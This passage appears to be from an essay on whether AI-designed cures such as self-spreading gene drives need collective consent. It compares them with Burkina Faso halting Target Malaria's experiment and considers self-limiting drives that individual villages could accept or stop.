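If an AI designed a pill for arthritis, each patient could decide whether to take it, without a public vote. The comparison with Burkina Faso holds if the AI designs something that spreads by itself, such as a gene drive or a contagious vaccine. Those affected would then face an irreversible change made by outsiders, and the problem would be worse if no human fully understood how it worked. Local scientists can at least study Target Malaria's mosquitoes and argue with the people who made them.

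The comparison also fails because Burkina Faso stopped an experiment, while Amodei is imagining cures that work. A government can reasonably object to its citizens being the first to test something. If the same cure had already ended malaria safely in a neighbouring country, the government would lose that reason and would have to explain to parents why their children were still dying of the disease.

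An AI might also make the collective decision easier. Biologists have proposed gene drives that stop spreading after a set number of generations, and an AI good enough to design a drive might make one that stays within a few kilometres. It would save fewer lives than a drive that crossed a continent, and people would have to keep releasing it. But a village could accept it without deciding for the whole region, and could change its mind by stopping the releases.
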